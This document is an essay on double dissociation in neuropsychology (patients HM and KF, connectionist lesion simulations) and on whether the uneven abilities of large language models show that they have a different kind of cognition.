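# Uneven abilities as evidence that AI has a different kind of cognition

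## Double dissociation in neuropsychology

Double dissociation is a pattern of evidence that neuropsychologists use to argue that two mental abilities depend on separate parts of the mind. A dissociation occurs when one ability is strong or intact in a person while another, which normally accompanies it, is weak or missing. In a double dissociation, one person has the first ability without the second, and another person has the second without the first. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. From the 1960s the method became the best-known tool of cognitive neuropsychology, which studies how the healthy mind works by examining what people lose after brain injury. Researchers have since used double dissociations in arguments about memory, reading, grammar, number and vision, and related arguments now appear in debates about whether AI systems have a different kind of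 mind from ours.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades over how much a double dissociation proves. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies traced the history of the method and defended it against papers such as "What do double dissociations prove?".

### HM and KF

The most famous pair of patients had opposite losses of memory. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes HM, a 29-year-old whose epilepsy had grown worse despite heavy medication. A surgeon removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, on the inner side of the brain, in both hemispheres. Afterward HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was fine. On digit span, a test in which the patient repeats a string of digits straight after hearing it, he managed six digits forward and five backward. The loss was not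 unique to HM. Scoville and Milner tested nine patients between one and a half and four years after such operations, and the loss seemed to grow with the amount of hippocampus removed.

HM's case alone was consistent with the theory of the day. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. On that model, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus an additional process, and HM had lost that additional process.

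The model does rule out the opposite case, a patient with a badly impaired short-term memory who still learns normally. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described such a patient, KF, in 1969 and 1970. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe. If an examiner read him two digits, he could recall only the first, and he did poorly with letters and words too. Yet he scored normally on a test of learning which items go together in pairs, a standard measure of whether new material gets into long-term memory. Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when she first suggested this reading of the case, that it was "theoretically impossible".

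Psychologists came to favour a new model, in which information has a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store people use for repeating digits. Damage to that route, or to long-term memory itself, produces deficits like HM's, and damage to the short-term store produces deficits like KF's. KF's case alone was enough to cast doubt on the old model, but HM's was needed to show that the two kinds of memory are separate. Without it, psychologists could have supposed that short-term memory was just more fragile than long-term memory.

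Something similar happened in reading research at about the same time. The dominant theory held that readers turn print into sound before they reach its meaning. But after a missile injury, patient GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He had reached roughly the right meaning, in the second case without getting any of the word's sounds right. John Marshall, who described GR's case with Freda Newcombe, had also said "impossible" when she first told him of such errors.

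### Teuber's definition and the later one

Damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell visual patterns apart, and Teuber wanted to know whether those lobes are specialised for vision. The fact that the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch is only weak evidence that they are, since vision may simply be more vulnerable to damage. Teuber knew of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley had reported in 1930 that rats lose the habit of running a complex maze once a lesion exceeds 15 per cent of the cortex, but keep the habit of running a simple maze after lesions of up to half. This difference does not imply that rats have one brain region for hard mazes and another for easy ones.

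Teuber therefore required a second patient. In his definition of double dissociation, patient A performs normally on Task I (such as touch) but poorly on Task II (such as vision), while patient B, *with a lesion at a different site*, shows the reverse pattern. B's failure on touch shows that touch is not simply more resistant to brain damage than vision.

Cognitive neuropsychologists later kept the two patients in the definition of double dissociation but dropped the reference to lesion sites. Max Coltheart, a founding editor of the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, explained that their field studies the mind rather than the brain. Teuber inferred that the two functions occupy different places in the brain, whereas his successors infer that the mind has different components for them, wherever those components are located.

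### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring the structure of a healthy mind from two patients requires assuming a lot. The most obvious assumption is modularity, the idea that the mind consists of somewhat independent components that each contribute to the performance of the whole, as in a stereo system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous a stronger notion, in which modules are innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, but Coltheart's modules need not have any of those properties.

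Another assumption, which Coltheart calls subtractivity, is that brain damage can impair or delete components of a mind, or the connections between them, but never adds new ones. Alfonso Caramazza had earlier called much the same assumption transparency. It lets researchers treat a patient's performance as that of a normal mind with something taken away. It still allows for workarounds, such as a new way of using the surviving components.

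Universality is the assumption that all healthy people share one architecture. They may differ in how well each component works, but a missing component counts as an abnormality. Together, HM and KF provide evidence about one theory only if universality holds, because otherwise their memories might have been organized differently before their injuries.

Caramazza concluded from this that researchers can average results from healthy people, who share an architecture. But two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components, so their average may not describe either of them. Cognitive neuropsychologists therefore prefer to study patients one at a time, which creates one of the method's worst problems.

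### Resource artefacts and crossover

A single dissociation is weak evidence of separate systems because the two tasks may differ only in difficulty. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, point out that many people can walk but hardly run, though both use the same legs. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on one resource, and when damage reduces it, the more demanding task fails first.

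Shallice showed in 1988 that two patients with opposite dissociations do not necessarily rule this out, although they appear to. Suppose a system has 100 units of some resource, damage reduces the number of units, and losing units never raises the score on any task. Performance on Task I tolerates modest damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. The invented scores below illustrate this pattern.

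| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (healthy) | 100 | 100 |
| 70 (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| 40 (patient B) | 20 | 40 |

Patient A does much better on Task I than on Task II, while Patient B does better on Task II. This satisfies a common definition of double dissociation. But Patient A does better than Patient B on both tasks, and damage to a single resource, more severe in B, can explain both patients' results.

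In a crossover, A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. For example, A might score 95 on Task I and 40 on Task II, while B scores 20 and 70. If both tasks depended on a single resource, A's higher score on Task I would mean that A had more of it left than B, and B's higher score on Task II would mean the opposite. Both cannot be true, so no single resource of this kind can produce these scores, whatever the shapes of the two curves, as long as neither curve ever rises with damage.

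The patients should be compared with each other on each task. Comparing the tasks within each patient is not enough, even if each patient is in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Suppose clinicians count 80 as the bottom of the normal range, and A scores 98 on Task I and 78 on Task II, while B scores 20 and 82. By the normal-range criterion this is a perfect double dissociation, but the two patients differ by only four points on Task II, which may well be noise. If Task II scores level off near 80 for anyone with damage, a single resource can again explain the results. Davies concludes that a statistically significant crossover matters more than whether the better scores are normal. HM and KF meet this standard because HM was far better than KF at repeating digits, and KF was far better than HM at learning new material.

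Resource artefacts also occur in computer simulations. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) used connectionist networks, which simulate many simple neuron-like units whose connections change with training. He trained one to handle regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones, with some items appearing much more often in training than others. He then gradually damaged the network. Its performance on frequent irregular items and infrequent regular items declined at different rates, so which type it did worse on could depend on the amount of damage.

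### Crossover without separate modules

A crossover in scores rules out one rival explanation but not others, and Shallice himself gave the neatest example of one that remains. Two patients could have small blind patches in different parts of the visual field, so that one sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other the reverse. Their scores would cross over, but the brain doesn't have separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. The cells form a continuous sheet, and the two injuries damaged different parts of it.

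Another rival explanation for a double dissociation is that the two tasks share nearly all their parts. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater imagines a physiologist who knows no anatomy and has to work out the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. The physiologist infers two digestive systems, but there is only one, with some small chemical differences late in the process. Chater adds that two tasks may use all the same parts and still dissociate because a person has a fallback for one and not for the other. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while someone with injured legs can write on a blackboard from a chair but cannot pick fruit from one.

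A working model is harder to dismiss than these analogies, which a defender of the method could reject because the mind is unlike a stomach. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that he and Shallice had trained to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. The letters of a word activated a layer of intermediate units, which activated units that stood for features of meaning. A loop of "clean-up" units then pulled this rough result towards the exact meaning of a known word. The network used both pathways for every word, but it came to rely more on the clean-up loop for concrete words because they had more features of meaning than abstract words.

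Removing 20 per cent of the feedforward connections in Plaut's network badly impaired its reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones, while removing 70 per cent of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. Human patients show the same two patterns. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words correctly and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. The usual reasoning would lead to the conclusion that the mind has separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but Plaut's network produces both patterns without such modules.

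Bullinaria thinks this is largely a quarrel about the word "module". He has a point, since the network's two pathways do contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. The double dissociation reflects this division, which nobody would have guessed from the tasks. But Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, which is harder to reconcile with Bullinaria's view.

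Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested the point in a simpler network with no intermediate layer and only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually reduced performance more on abstract words, but in some copies it did so more on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning reduced performance only on concrete words. However, they used a lenient standard, counting a double dissociation whenever some copies did worse on one kind of word and other copies on the other, the kind of pattern that Shallice had shown to be unsafe as evidence. The result is therefore better evidence of what researchers accept as a double dissociation than of what a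 strict crossover can show.

Juola and Plunkett (1998) also studied random damage, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They trained one network to form the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of English verbs. Psychologists had claimed that regular forms ("houses") and irregular forms ("mice") need separate mental mechanisms, partly because of double dissociations. This network used a single mechanism for all of them. Juola and Plunkett lesioned it 1,065 times, each time cutting a random 3 per cent of the connections, so that every lesion was equally severe. The scores formed a skewed bell curve, with most of the lesioned networks moderately impaired. At the extremes, some did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the opposite.

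They argue that neurologists see mostly unremarkable patients and write up the strange ones. If a journal publishes only the extremes of a normal distribution, its readers will find double dissociations whether or not the mind has separate parts. The preference for single cases leaves neuropsychology open to this selection bias.

One weakness of the simulation is that its vocabulary contained only 26 irregular nouns. The undamaged network got 20 of them right, so a single word moves the score by five percentage points, and extreme scores are more likely to arise by chance. Bullinaria raises a related worry that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it behaves like a separate module. When he and Chater made their networks larger, apparent double dissociations disappeared, leaving only a one-way pattern in which regular items survive better than irregular ones. But Bullinaria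 allows that overall damage to one distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation when frequency and regularity have opposing effects.

Plunkett and Bandelow returned to the question in 2006 with 13,720 lesions to a network of the same kind, and Davies reports their figures. They counted performance as intact at 95 per cent or more of the undamaged level and as impaired at 50 per cent or less. Of the lesioned networks, 126 were intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, and one showed the reverse. Pairing that one with each of the 126 gives 126 opposite pairs among roughly 94 million possible pairs, or about 1.3 in a million.

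This number has two possible interpretations. If a researcher picked two patients at random and found a strict double dissociation, a single mechanism would be a very poor explanation. If the field has searched thousands of patients for such pairs, finding one would be unsurprising even with a single mechanism. Published case studies can't show which description fits clinical research better, because they leave out the patients nobody wrote up.

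Chater and Ganis had meanwhile shown that double dissociation can identify the wrong modules even in a system that really is modular. They gave two tasks to a type of flip-flop, a simple electronic circuit that stores one bit of computer memory. In repetition, it passes on each "a" or "b" as it arrives, and in rehearsal, it keeps one letter and ignores any that follow. Of the 30 possible lesions they examined, such as cutting a wire or breaking a logic gate, five abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both.

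A neuropsychologist with only those results would draw one box for repetition, one for rehearsal, and a third that chooses between them, where damage disrupts both. The actual circuit has seven gates. Half of it controls whether input gets through, the other half holds the current letter, and both tasks use both halves. The double dissociation therefore seems to exclude the correct diagram. Chater and Ganis trace the error to the idea of a resource. A gate with two inputs can break in several equally severe ways that affect the two tasks quite differently, and no single measure of how much is left captures that. The circuit is far simpler than a brain, and they offer it only as an illustration, but it would be odd if the method became more reliable in more complicated systems.

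### The inference as a best explanation

Davies accepts these demonstrations but denies that they refute anything neuropsychologists need to believe. They show that separate modules cannot be deduced from a double dissociation, but in his view the field never relied on such a deduction. He says it used inference to the best explanation, as the rest of science does, listing the theories that could account for the evidence and choosing the one that is most probable and explains most. He observes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times do not entail theories either.

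As history this is slightly generous. Teuber wrote that double dissociation was what one needs for "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that colleagues had begun to treat explanations by separate subsystems almost as logical inferences. As an account of how the reasoning ought to go, it seems right, and it has a precise form in Bayes' theorem. Take two rival theories, one on which two mechanisms underlie a pair of tasks and one on which a single mechanism does. The theorem gives the odds between them:

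new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are the probability of two mechanisms divided by the probability of one, as judged before anyone saw the patients. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a double dissociation if there are two mechanisms divided by its probability if there is one. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If a double dissociation is ten times more likely with two mechanisms than with one, and other evidence had put the old odds at 1 to 50, the new odds are 1 to 5, so a single mechanism is still more probable.

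On this view, the network models contribute to the method more than they attack it. When theories were drawn as boxes and arrows, separate boxes were the only explanation of a double dissociation that anyone could picture, so psychologists accepted that explanation by default. Plaut, Plunkett and others offered alternative explanations, and we can estimate how probable a double dissociation is under each. Plunkett and Bandelow's work estimates this probability for one mechanism. Davies points out that a comparable estimate for two mechanisms would require doing the same random damage to a network with two routes.

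How often each dissociation occurs among patients can also help tell the theories apart, because one was more than a hundred times rarer than the other in the single-route network, and nothing in a two-route theory requires such an imbalance. Lesion sites can help too. Plunkett and Bandelow grant that a double dissociation is stronger evidence if the two patients' lesions do not overlap, which restores the condition in Teuber's definition that his successors had dropped.

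Chater's view is closer to Davies's than his examples suggest. He rejects double dissociation as a general principle for discovering the mind's parts. But he thinks that patients constrain theories case by case, and that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it. KF's case was evidence of this kind against the old theory of memory.

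### Disorders of development

HM, KF and GR were adults whose minds had developed normally before an injury. Neuropsychologists have also used evidence from people who never had the missing ability. Juola and Plunkett mention one such pair from the debate over regular and irregular forms. Regular forms seemed relatively well preserved in studies of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, while irregular forms seemed relatively well preserved in studies of specific language impairment, in which a child's language develops poorly with no general cause to explain it.

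People with developmental disorders may have the same pattern of scores as HM and KF, but inferences from their scores are less secure. A patient with an acquired dissociation once had the standard architecture and lost part of it through injury, so we can use subtractivity to interpret what remains. In a developmental disorder, there was never a complete system to subtract from. The child's mind has organised itself under unusual conditions from the beginning, and may have arrived at a different organisation. Annette Karmiloff-Smith concluded that developmental disorders provide no evidence about the components of the typical mind.

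Davies notes a complication that supports some of Karmiloff-Smith's caution. Two components may work independently in an adult but depend on each other while a child is learning, so an early weakness in one can impair both. He does not think this prevents psychologists from describing developmental disorders in terms of the normal adult system. *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article by Karmiloff-Smith and Michael Thomas, agrees with her about development and also argues that the usual reasoning is no safer for acquired disorders when applied uncritically.

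In his post *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Edouard Machery defends the use of such cases. A reader objected that when one brain region fails to develop normally, a neighbouring process may take it over, with odd results. Machery replied that this plasticity is evidence against Karmiloff-Smith's view. He argued that if a nearly normal set of abilities can develop despite an abnormal brain, then development must be robust, and an early injury does not remake the whole architecture.

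He added, though, that the systems growing in abnormal regions typically process information in their own peculiar ways. This concession is awkward for him, because a person with a developmental disorder might then get a normal score on a test by a method no typical adult uses, and no one could tell from the score alone.

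## The argument from uneven abilities to a different kind of mind

Someone with a developmental disorder shares a species, a body and much of a childhood with the people whose scores set the norm. An AI system shares none of these, so a normal score is even weaker evidence that it works in the normal way. Much of the debate concerns large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They are trained on trillions of words to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. LLMs can do some things that few people can do and fail at others that almost everyone finds easy. Some philosophers and AI researchers suspect that such a system is a different kind of mind, rather than a weaker or stronger version of a human one.

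This line of reasoning, the profile argument, has four steps:

1. In humans, abilities X and Y go together.
2. An AI system has X without Y.
3. The best explanation is that the system achieves X by a different organisation from ours.
4. A difference of that sort makes the system's cognition a different cognitive kind.

For example, X might be solving competition mathematics problems, and Y might be counting the letters in a word. A cognitive kind is a category of minds or mental capacities whose members are organised similarly enough that what we learn about some of them helps explain and predict the others.

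The argument can have a local or a global conclusion. The local conclusion is that one of an LLM's capacities, such as its mathematics or its understanding of language, differs in kind from ours. The global conclusion is that the whole system has a different kind of mind, and this needs far more evidence. A bat finds insects by sonar, which is surely a different kind of perception from sight, but we can't infer from its sonar that its memory works differently too.

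### Strange intelligence, savants and ghosts

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, come close to the profile argument. They reject the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale, with narrow programs below humans and superintelligence above them. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A being can be good at some goals in some environments and hopeless at others. To reduce this to one number, someone has to choose which types of task to include and how much each counts, and different choices would be about as plausible but give a very different number.

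In their view, AI systems are likely to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman capacities with errors that few humans would make. Its opposite is familiar intelligence, which something has to the degree that it thinks like us. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, tests outward familiarity. Comparisons of ability profiles do too. A profile is a pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses across many tasks, measured against a stated norm. But the profile argument draws a conclusion about inward familiarity.

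Chilson and Schwitzgebel define strangeness as a lack of similarity, which is a matter of degree rather than kind. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs are, and AI is stranger than either. Strangeness also depends on who "we" are. They say that a hunter-gatherer's intelligence will be less familiar to a typical member of a rich Western society than a neighbour's, but this doesn't imply that the hunter-gatherer has a different kind of mind. They think AI is very different from us, because they believe it relies on methods alien to our cognition, but they don't specify how different a mind must be to count as a different kind.

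In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes today's chatbots as "savant systems". She counts them as general intelligences, along with humans, dogs and octopuses, because they integrate material from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. But she does not count them as strict AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match the cognitive capabilities of a normal human. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, and its makers would have to "dumb down" such skills to make it match us. She infers that AI could surpass us without first becoming like us.

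Savant systems also have deficits. Schneider lists fabricated answers ("hallucinations"), a tendency to agree with the user, biased content and erratic behaviour. She thinks certain deficits are characteristic of LLMs as a class, much as certain biases are characteristic of human reasoning, which comes close to claiming that LLMs have a distinct kind of cognition. However, people usually define strict AGI by its behaviour and not by its algorithms, so a system that falls short of it may or may not be organised differently. Schneider attributes hallucination to the way LLMs extrapolate patterns, agreeableness to training on feedback from users, who like to hear their own views, and bias to biased data. The last two are rival explanations, because they account for an uneven profile without assuming a distinct kind of cognition.

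Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, comes closest to the global conclusion. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he wrote that AI researchers are summoning ghosts rather than building animals. He called ghosts "a fundamentally different kind of point in the space of possible intelligences". A baby zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has prepared its brain, whereas an LLM gets its starting point by imitating human documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

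In a later post, *The space of minds*, he attributed the jaggedness of LLMs to the pressures that shape them. Animals have to handle many kinds of tasks, and failing at any of them can kill them. LLMs are rewarded for imitating text, solving set problems and pleasing users, and they don't die if they fail at a task such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

Karpathy is less certain of the difference than his image of ghosts suggests. He thinks further training might make the ghosts more like animals, which would make the difference only "a matter of initialization", but he also thinks they may diverge permanently. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called LLMs "a different kind of intelligence" and then said that developers could and should make them more animal-like. He also described some "almost surprising" analogies between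 LLMs and people, comparing the text an LLM is currently reading to working memory, and the knowledge it stored in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

The profile argument reasons from a system's behaviour to how it is organised. None of these authors makes quite this argument, because they reason mainly in the opposite direction, from how AI systems arise, or how engineers build them, to how they behave. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a radically different process *should* fail in different ways, and Karpathy treats jaggedness as one effect of unusual training. Even if a different process would produce uneven abilities, a system's uneven abilities may have another cause.

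We already know that LLMs and brains differ physically. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, point out that if the definition of an ability included its physical basis, no LLM could have any human ability, and we would know this without running an experiment. They therefore compare humans and LLMs at the level of algorithms, the steps by which each processes information. The argument from uneven abilities is interesting only if it can show a difference at that level.

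### Do the abilities go together in people?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use a single statistical dimension, the general factor, to account for much of this correlation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are sceptical, and follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have various specific intellectual capacities instead of an all-purpose one. This creates some tension in their position, because the more weakly human abilities are correlated, the less strange it is for an AI system to be good at some things and bad at others. They can reply that there is a typical human pattern of abilities even if no single number sums it up.

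Abilities can also go together more strictly, so that almost nobody has X without Y. For example, any adult who can solve competition problems can count the letters in a word. The profile argument works best with pairs like this, because when two abilities are only modestly correlated, many people are good at just one of them.

But even a universal association may come from how people learn rather than how the abilities work. Everyone who learns algebra has already learned to count, but a system that learned both from text, in no particular order, might well learn algebra without learning to count. Learning new facts and repeating digits also go together in nearly everyone, yet KF could learn new facts and could barely repeat digits.

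Some people do not fit the usual pattern. Calendrical savants, for example, have a cognitive or developmental disability but can name the day of the week for any date over decades or even centuries. So the first step of the argument has to use the typical adult as its norm, which is a choice about whom to compare the machine with.

### Has the system really got X and not Y?

The second step is about competence, but tests measure performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes. They use the term "Type-I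 anthropocentrism" for the opposite mistake of treating every failure as a sign of missing competence.

Tests can produce misleading failures when they make demands unrelated to the ability being tested. The psychologists Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a language model is sensitive to grammar. One was to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so a model can track grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

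Researchers can find it hard to agree on what counts as an irrelevant demand. Webb and colleagues reported that LLMs matched or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters, in which the solver works out how one string changed and changes another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that LLMs lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, and that LLMs count badly unless they can run code. Mitchell objected that humans solve these puzzles without counting. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb, arguing that humans also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but find this easy because they can look back at the alphabet as often as they like.

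Another cause is too little computation before answering. Pfau and colleagues gave transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, sets of numbers and trained them to decide whether any three added up to zero. The networks could reach perfect accuracy if they first produced a run of meaningless filler such as dots, but did no better than baseline if they had to answer at once. The filler only gave them more steps in which to work on the problem.

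Finally, one process can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It learned a general method that worked, but its memorised answers kept its scores on new problems low until later in training, when it lost those answers.

Scores can also mislead about X. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that an LLM may do well because the test questions, or similar ones, were in its training data, or because it exploits a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers. If its performance then collapses after trivial changes to the questions, the system never had X, so it lacks both abilities and there is no dissociation to explain.

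*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty LLMs have had counting the r's in "strawberry". LLMs receive text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so "strawberry" might reach an LLM as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues say that the failure is more like a limit on perception than a limit on thought. This seems right, but it also means that LLMs differ from human readers, who can see the letters. The same is true of the filler experiment. A transformer's need to write something down to get more computation is irrelevant to whether it can do the sum, but very relevant to whether it works as we do. An explanation showing that a failure doesn't reflect a lack of competence may therefore be better evidence of a different organisation than the failure was.

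### Is a different organisation the best explanation?

Neuropsychologists made two assumptions about HM, subtractivity and universality, that don't carry over to an LLM. Subtractivity doesn't apply because an LLM isn't a human mind with parts removed. Universality can't be assumed because the dispute is about whether an LLM shares an architecture with the humans it is compared with.

The closest precedent for uneven abilities in AI is a developmental disorder, and Karmiloff-Smith's caution about such cases applies at least as strongly to a network trained entirely on documents.

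A crossover between an AI model and people would still show that the AI is not a human-like system with more or less of some single resource. This counts against the linear model that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. But a chess master and a violinist also show a crossover. Each is far better than the other at something, yet they have the same kind of mind and have practiced different things. An LLM's education differs from a person's much more than theirs differ from each other, so a crossover between an LLM and people could also come from education.

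A gap between X and Y has at least four possible explanations, and each leads us to expect different results from further research.

| Explanation of the gap | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Different training | Suitable practice on Y closes the gap |
| Unsuitable test format | A format that suits the system closes the gap |
| Selective reporting | A fresh and representative set of questions shows a smaller gap |
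| Different organisation | The gap tends to persist, and the errors fit the system's own method |

These tests aren't conclusive. A system that practises Y may memorise answers instead of acquiring the ability, and one with an unusual organisation may still learn to do Y in its own way. But the table does show why an uneven profile is weak evidence by itself. An LLM's training is so unusual that we would expect uneven abilities whether or not its organisation is like ours, so finding them barely changes the odds that its organisation is different. A pattern of errors that a particular method would produce, but lack of practice would not, can be much stronger evidence.

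Selective reporting is a bigger problem here than in neuropsychology, because clinicians have to wait for patients with unusual deficits, whereas AI researchers can search for strange failures automatically. They have done this most with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. By changing an image in ways people can't see, researchers can make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow and colleagues took such "adversarial examples" to suggest that the classifiers hadn't learned the true concepts and had only built a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary pictures.

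Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer a different reading, based on a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that humans don't notice. On this reading, the mistakes come from a method that works well on ordinary images but uses different cues from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to human optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. This is the most persuasive form of the profile argument, but only because of the experiments on image features. The strange errors alone fit Goodfellow's interpretation just as well.

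People also make some of the errors that seem strange in LLMs. They often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or smaller LLMs often gave the same answer. Someone who had tested only the LLMs might have counted this as an error people don't make.

### What makes something a cognitive kind?

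If an LLM does achieve X by a different organisation, whether this makes it a different cognitive kind depends on what a kind is. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, draws on the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought that a good classification groups things so that we can make true general statements about them. Gold is a kind because what chemists learn from one sample holds for the rest. Things that weigh less than a kilogram do not form a kind, because there is almost nothing else to learn about them as a group.

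The philosopher Richard Boyd explained such generalisations by describing a kind as a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism keeps together. Members of an animal species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors, and an individual that lacks one of the traits still belongs. Khalidi argues that the strict version of this account is too demanding, because often no single mechanism holds the properties together and independent causes may repeatedly produce the same combination. He thinks of kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties or sets of properties that have systematic causal connections with others.

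The two accounts lead to different conclusions about Schneider's list of deficits. If agreeableness comes from user feedback and bias from the data, developers could in principle fix one without affecting the other, so on Boyd's strict account the deficits don't form much of a kind. Karpathy's story might supply a common mechanism, since training a model to imitate documents and then rewarding some of its outputs could produce the whole cluster. On Khalidi's account, LLMs probably already qualify as a kind. If we know only that a system is an LLM, we can predict that it takes tokens as input and that it will sometimes invent answers.

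However, LLMs could be a real kind without having a different kind of mind. Khalidi also mentions "bilingual" as a category into which cognitive scientists sort people. Bilinguals may well be a kind in his sense, since knowing that someone is bilingual allows many predictions, yet no one thinks that they have a different kind of mind. To establish that LLMs do, one would have to show that the generalisations of human psychology mostly fail for them.

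Whether an LLM has a different kind of ability can depend on what we want to predict. Millière and Rathkopf imagine an LLM that has learned a general algorithm for addition, somewhat different from the one people use. They insist that it really can add, and they criticise the assumption that "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds", which they call Type-II anthropocentrism. If we want to predict its answers, we can group it with people who add reliably. If we want to predict its mistakes, we have reason to classify it separately, because a person who adds column by column may forget to carry a digit, while the LLM will make different mistakes. Khalidi holds that human interests select which causal structures we study but do not create them, so both classifications could be real. Someone who claims that an LLM has a different kind of understanding therefore needs to say which generalisations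 about human understanding don't apply to it.

Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to start with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, and to revise their categories as they learn how LLMs work. They suggest that this research may eventually produce a "novel ontology of cognitive kinds", which would explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than human categories do. A gap between two test scores would be a very early step towards such an ontology.

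### Why patients and savants don't count as other kinds of mind

HM satisfies the first two steps of the profile argument, since he could repeat digits but could not remember new events. Yet psychologists did not conclude that he had a different kind of mind, because they could explain his abilities with a theory of the ordinary mind with one component missing. Nearly everything they knew about other people still applied to him.

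GR, who read "daughter" as "sister", is a similar case. He seems to have relied on a route from print to meaning that ordinary readers also have. Children with developmental dyslexia are a harder case, because some of them may arrive at the right word by a method that typical readers don't use. That could justify concluding that they have a different kind of reading, but not a different kind of mind, since a child can read in an unusual way and still remember, see and make friends in the usual way.

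Savants have the most uneven profiles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorse the music theorist Joseph Straus's suggestion that we see savant skills as part of normal human variation and not as a medical oddity. They also explain that many autistic people dislike the concept because it replaced the term "idiot savant", a stereotype that has followed autistic people even though most savant lore does not fit them. Schneider's label carries some of this history, as does the habit of treating an unusual profile as a sign of an alien mind.

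We don't conclude that these patients and savants have a different kind of mind because we know that they have human brains and had human childhoods, and that the rest of what they do fits human psychology. We have no such knowledge about LLMs, so we lack this reason to resist the conclusion, but we still need a reason to accept it.

Neuropsychologists have used dissociations mostly to distinguish kinds of ability rather than kinds of mind. HM's case contributed to the distinction between long-term and short-term memory. It also helped to persuade psychologists that learning a skill differs from remembering an event, because he got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days although he didn't remember having practised.

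Machery applied similar reasoning to concepts in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, drawing partly on evidence from patients. Psychologists had used the word "concept" for stored information about the typical dog, for memories of particular dogs, and for causal knowledge about what makes something a dog. Machery argued that these have so little in common that "concept" isn't a useful scientific category and psychologists should drop it.

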